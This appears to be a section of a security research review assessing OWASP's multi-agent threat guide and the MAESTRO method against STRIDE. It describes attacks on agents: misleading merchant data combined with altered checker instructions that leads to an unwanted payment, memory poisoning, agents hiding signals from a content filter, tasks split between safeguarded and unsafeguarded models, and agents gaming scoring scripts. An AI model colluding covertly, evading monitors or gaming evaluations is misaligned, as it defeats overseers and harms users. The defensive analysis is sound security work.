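OWASP says the guide applies its taxonomy to "real-world multi-agent systems", but only ElizaOS clearly fits that description. The playbook's MAESTRO case studies classify the expense system as a single agent, and MCP mainly connects agents to tools.

The case studies highlight 17 extended threats across the three systems. The table sorts them by what each threat needs to arise. Some placements are debatable. For example, a conventional trading program can also get stuck in a loop.

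| System | Several agents | A language model, its document search or an agent's choices | Ordinary software or security faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claims | None | T16 inconsistency; T17 outdated policies; T18 RAG manipulation; T19 skipped steps | T22 leaked credentials; T23 log deletion; T24 wrong spending limits |
| ElizaOS | T38 emergent collusion | T32 runaway agent | T29 malicious plugins; T34 wallet-key theft |
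| MCP | None | T39 excessive tool use | T40 client impersonation; T41 mismatched schemas; T42 client interference; T43 missing firewall; T47 rogue servers |

By this count, ten of the 17 threats are ordinary faults and only one requires several agents. The ordinary faults still belong in a threat model, since an attacker with leaked credentials can steal money whether or not the victim uses AI. Agents can also make these faults more harmful. For example, an agent may follow instructions in a rogue server's unexpected response that a conventional program might reject. But security teams already have controls for leaked credentials and missing firewalls, so readers learn little from these threats about what is new in multi-agent systems.

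The number of agents also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. OWASP's own threat model of an expense workflow, in *Agentic AI*, includes a logging agent and mentions a human-resources agent. An attacker uses the logging agent to erase fraudulent transactions, and a compromised human-resources agent grants false salary increases that the payroll system pays. Even a single expense agent can have coordination problems if it runs in several copies. Two copies might each approve a claim against the last $1,000 of a budget because neither has seen the other's decision.

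The table covers only the case studies' key findings, so the guide may contain more about groups of agents. Hacker Noob Tips mentions small biases in individual agents that combine into a large one, and sensitive data that spreads from agent to agent. The playbook also lists MAESTRO threats that an analyst can skip when a system has only one agent, including poisoned messages between agents. However, the playbook's list for single agents still includes the chain from an invented rule to an improper payment.

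None of the three case studies includes the common arrangement in which one agent coordinates specialist agents. One gap that Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt find in OWASP's taxonomy is breakdowns in reasoning between planning and executing agents.

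## Does the method find threats that others miss, and what does it miss?

Researchers used MAESTRO to list 48 threats to a payment protocol, and an automated STRIDE analysis missed a third of them. This is the closest thing to a comparative test, but it could not show what MAESTRO itself missed, because the STRIDE analysis was scored against the researchers' own list. Other work suggests that MAESTRO has gaps, especially in its coverage of how legitimate agents affect one another.

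### A comparison with STRIDE

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for AI agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on mandates, signed digital records of what the user has authorized. The signature protects a mandate from later changes but does not protect the product descriptions, tool results and messages the agent used to write it.

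The researchers considered five ways to deploy the protocol. In the simplest, one shopping agent deals with one merchant agent, and in another, both sides share an MCP server. After listing their 48 threats, they ran each deployment once through STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to perform a STRIDE analysis. They gave it a description of the protocol but withheld MAESTRO's terms and their own list. A second language model then compared each of the 48 threats with the 124 threat scenarios STRIDE-GPT produced.

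A full match had to cover the affected component, the failure, its effect and the relevant type of deployment. A partial match covered the main failure and its effect but missed some protocol-specific detail.

| Family of threats | What goes wrong | Full match | Partial match | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | Misleading information causes the agent to write an order the user did not intend | 4 | 2 | 4 |
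| Authority spoofing | The system attributes an approval to the wrong party | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain and trust roots | The system relies on tampered software or a fake service | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| State binding | Someone reuses an approval, or it no longer matches the transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountability | The records do not show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 19 | 13 | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT therefore found 67% of the threats at least partly. It found none that the researchers had missed, since all 124 of its scenarios matched a threat on their list.

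The results by family only partly fit Huang's case against STRIDE. The tool found six of the ten threats that involve misleading an agent, though a method designed for conventional software might be expected to do poorly on them. It did worst on accountability, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six classes. The numbers are small, and the paper does not name the missed threats, so readers cannot tell whether any were among the eight that the researchers rated as high risk.

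The larger problem is that the answer key contains only threats MAESTRO found. MAESTRO therefore gets 48 out of 48 by definition, and a threat that both methods missed does not count against either. If the protocol had 60 threats, MAESTRO's coverage would be 80% and STRIDE-GPT's 53%.

STRIDE-GPT found no threats that the researchers had not already listed, which is better evidence for MAESTRO because the test could have turned out differently. But a partial match was enough for a scenario to count as listed, so some scenarios may have contained details the researchers had overlooked.

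The researchers also put far more work into their own list than into STRIDE-GPT's. They divided each transaction into five phases and mapped 11 attack surfaces and 18 attacker capabilities, none of which MAESTRO supplies, but ran STRIDE-GPT only once on each deployment. This extra work may explain their longer list as much as MAESTRO's seven layers do. They excluded the Cloud Security Alliance's automated MAESTRO Analyzer as a baseline because it uses the same framework as their list and so would not be independent. But running the Analyzer and STRIDE-GPT on the same descriptions would have compared the two methods more fairly.

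The count of 16 missed threats may also be too high. The researchers checked the 32 matches by hand and downgraded one from full to partial, but they did not check the 16 misses in the same way. Two outside specialists confirmed that the 16 were valid threats and not duplicates of the matched ones, but they did not search STRIDE-GPT's output for matches that the language model had overlooked.

Published attacks could serve as an independent answer key. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security research, identifies 44 works that mainly evaluate security, and 42 of them test an attack or failure. Separate teams could apply MAESTRO and STRIDE to the same systems without knowing the results. Researchers could then count how many of the attacks each method predicted.

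### Testing the threats on working systems

Aviv and colleagues also built their own deployment of the protocol, because no complete public one existed, and carried out attacks on it that demonstrated all eight high-risk threats. This is good evidence that the threats are feasible, although a real deployment might have protections that theirs lacked.

In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. A second agent checks spending permissions, but its altered instructions make it accept exceptions that seem justified. A dishonest merchant writes in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need authorization for up to $80, and the merchant's pricing tool returns the higher limit. The checking agent gives no warning, and the user approves the request. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

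The attack needs both the altered instructions and the merchant's misleading data, so a reviewer who looks at either alone could underestimate the danger. This supports MAESTRO's emphasis on connections between components. The researchers' remedy is for ordinary software to reject any limit above the one the user set.

A study at Texas Tech University provides weaker evidence. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used MAESTRO to identify ten threats to a prototype agent that monitors network traffic, then tested two of them.

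The first test replayed traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The attack slowed the agent's dashboard, which normally updated every seven or eight seconds, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the delay. The interval between updates rose to just over 13 seconds according to one passage, but grew about 13-fold according to another, which would make it more than a minute and a half.

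The second test added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent concluded that it was in a dangerous environment and recorded traffic for longer, which produced very large files and slowed its detection of real attacks.

Both tests reveal weaknesses in the prototype, but they give little evidence about whether MAESTRO is better than another method. An analyst using STRIDE could have found the first weakness under denial of service and the second under tampering. The second test shows a fault spreading from stored data to computing resources, as cross-layer analysis would predict. However, the prototype ran on a single machine, and Zambare and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalize to distributed agents.

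Their risk ratings also show how a threat model can mislead. They rated each threat's likelihood, impact and exploitability from 1 to 3 and multiplied the ratings. Poisoning the agent's stored knowledge scored 9 out of 27, tied for the lowest of the ten threats, because they rated it hard to exploit. Yet their test only required editing an unprotected file, and they describe the attack as low-effort. An exploitability rating of 3 would have raised the score to 27, tied for the highest. A team that trusted the ranking might have addressed this weakness last.

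The loose boundaries between layers also led to inconsistent classifications. One of the paper's tables places supply-chain compromise in the security and compliance layer, and another places it in data operations. The first table puts attacks between agents in the agent ecosystem layer, while the second puts them in agent frameworks.

### Failures between legitimate agents

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose 17 further classes of threat. They judge that the guide omits ten of these and partly covers the other seven. They give examples but do not measure how often the failures occur.

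The method partly covers goal drift, in which a goal changes as it passes along a chain of agents. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest supplier that meets a safety standard. A planning agent asks a second agent for "approved, low-cost suppliers", and the second asks a third for "the cheapest supplier". The third agent may do exactly what it was told and still choose an unsafe supplier. The guide covers attackers who manipulate an agent's goal, but this example involves no attacker. Huang's goal misalignment cascade comes closer, but it starts with one agent whose goal has gone wrong, whereas drift can build up through small changes at every step.

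In covert coordination, agents develop hidden signals. For example, a planner and a verifier might come to share a marker that gets their messages past a content filter that checks only for explicit wording. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt consider this threat absent from the guide. The ElizaOS example of emergent collusion does not contradict them, because its agents need no secret messages. Monitoring trades might reveal that kind of collusion, but not a code hidden in ordinary text.

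In the third class, agents that are each safe alone are harmful together. An attacker might give the coding part of a task to a model that refuses dangerous requests, and the rest to a model whose safeguards no longer work. Neither model produces the harmful result by itself, so checks on individual agents may miss it.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt also judge this class absent, which seems too strict. The collusion example already shows individually permitted trades causing harm, although no attacker organizes them. OWASP's taxonomy has a scenario with an attacker, in which a fraudulent transaction is split among several low-privilege agents. Neither example involves the deliberate use of models with different safety rules.

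An analyst can also find this kind of threat with MAESTRO. The list by Aviv and colleagues includes a chain of agents whose actions are each valid but together result in a purchase the user did not want. The method can therefore find at least some threats that the guide omits, though a team that relies on the guide's examples may not think to look for them.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt are also too strict in listing metric overfitting and flawed evaluation methods as absent from the guide. "Partly covered" would be more accurate for both, because Huang's threats for the evaluation and observability layer include the manipulation of evaluation metrics, where an attacker biases the tests used to judge an agent. That threat is limited to deliberate interference, so it leaves out agents that learn to insert keywords that a scoring script rewards, and verifiers that accept false answers because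 their criteria are vague.

Reclassifying these two and the class of individually safe agents would leave seven classes absent and ten partly covered. Most of the seven concern relations between legitimate agents. For instance, a planner may force through an action despite a verifier's objections, or an agent's confident tone may persuade a verifier to accept faulty work. In another of the seven, a security filter removes context from a message, which causes the receiving agent to return the wrong data or disclose sensitive information.

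Such failures are hard to predict from a diagram, which may show only that two agents exchange messages. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt recommend running agents together for long periods and recording what they do. They also suggest delaying or corrupting messages to see whether other agents recover, and planting false information in some agents to measure how far it spreads. These tests would complement a threat model because agents may develop a signal that no analyst anticipated.

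### OWASP's lead over other frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first with 65.3%. A US Defense Department toolkit and ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework from researchers at Amazon Web Services, tied for second with 62.2%.

The percentages are the shares of threats that a framework covered, meaning it scored 2 or 3. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance on a threat, 2 meant moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 meant a direct and specific remedy. OWASP scored 3 on only 28 threats, or 14.5%, so most of its coverage was moderate or indirect. Its average score was 1.8, and a framework with no relevant guidance would still average 1.

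The result is also weak evidence about the multi-agent guide, because the OWASP entry combines five documents. They cover a threat taxonomy, threat modeling with MAESTRO, security controls, a Top 10 list and governance. The multi-agent guide is probably the MAESTRO document, but it has no score of its own. Nguyen and colleagues cite two OWASP publications by name when they describe the entry, the Top 10 for agentic applications and a guide to securing such applications. Many of the strengths they credit to OWASP are controls linked to the Top 10, such as validating what agents write to memory.

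OWASP scored highest, or tied for highest, on tool use, injection attacks, identity, and memory poisoning. It did not lead on non-determinism, where the 16 frameworks had their lowest average score. The guide lists non-determinism as one of its four amplifying factors, but listing it does not give a team a control for it. The Defense Department toolkit led this category because it requires specific monitoring tools.

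The list of threats is open to question. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to draft about 1,700 candidates from technical descriptions of agent systems, and a certified specialist then reviewed them. The final 193 all count equally, whether common or obscure. One of the five threats that no framework covers is a catch-all called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", for which a framework could hardly offer a specific remedy. OWASP leads by about three percentage points, or six threats, so a different list could easily change the order.

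### Use in practice

Practitioners have suggested ways to fit MAESTRO into existing work. Bishop Fox, a security testing firm, recommends using it alongside STRIDE. This makes sense because even a single automated STRIDE pass on each deployment found most of the threats in the payment study. Schneider, another practitioner, recommends following attack scenarios from one component to the next, which suits attacks like the one on the camera buyer.

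Leath and Huang propose automating MAESTRO in code review. Both have a stake in the framework, which Huang created. Automation would let a team repeat the analysis whenever its code changes, but some threats are hard to see in code. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner for the threats on their list and tested it on their own deployments. In the deployment with several agents on each side, checks of code and configuration found two of five threats. Comparing the rules that different agents followed raised the total to three, and simulated attacks added none. The scanner missed poisoned context and the chain of individually valid actions in every run.

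OWASP also uses MAESTRO in its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). This is a sign of adoption, but it does not show that MAESTRO finds more threats than other methods. AIVSS averages a conventional severity score with a score for ten properties of agents, such as autonomy and memory use, then adjusts the result for how well established the attack is and what protections are in place. In the payment study, reusing a mandate scored 6.3 with one agent on each side and 6.7 with several, because several agents could use the same authorization at once.

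The system appears to produce fairly consistent ratings. Aviv and colleagues asked eight specialists to each rate 15 threats from a sample of 25. Their answers led to the same severity band as the original rating in 111 of 120 cases. But the specialists were given the threats, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would have found the same ones themselves.
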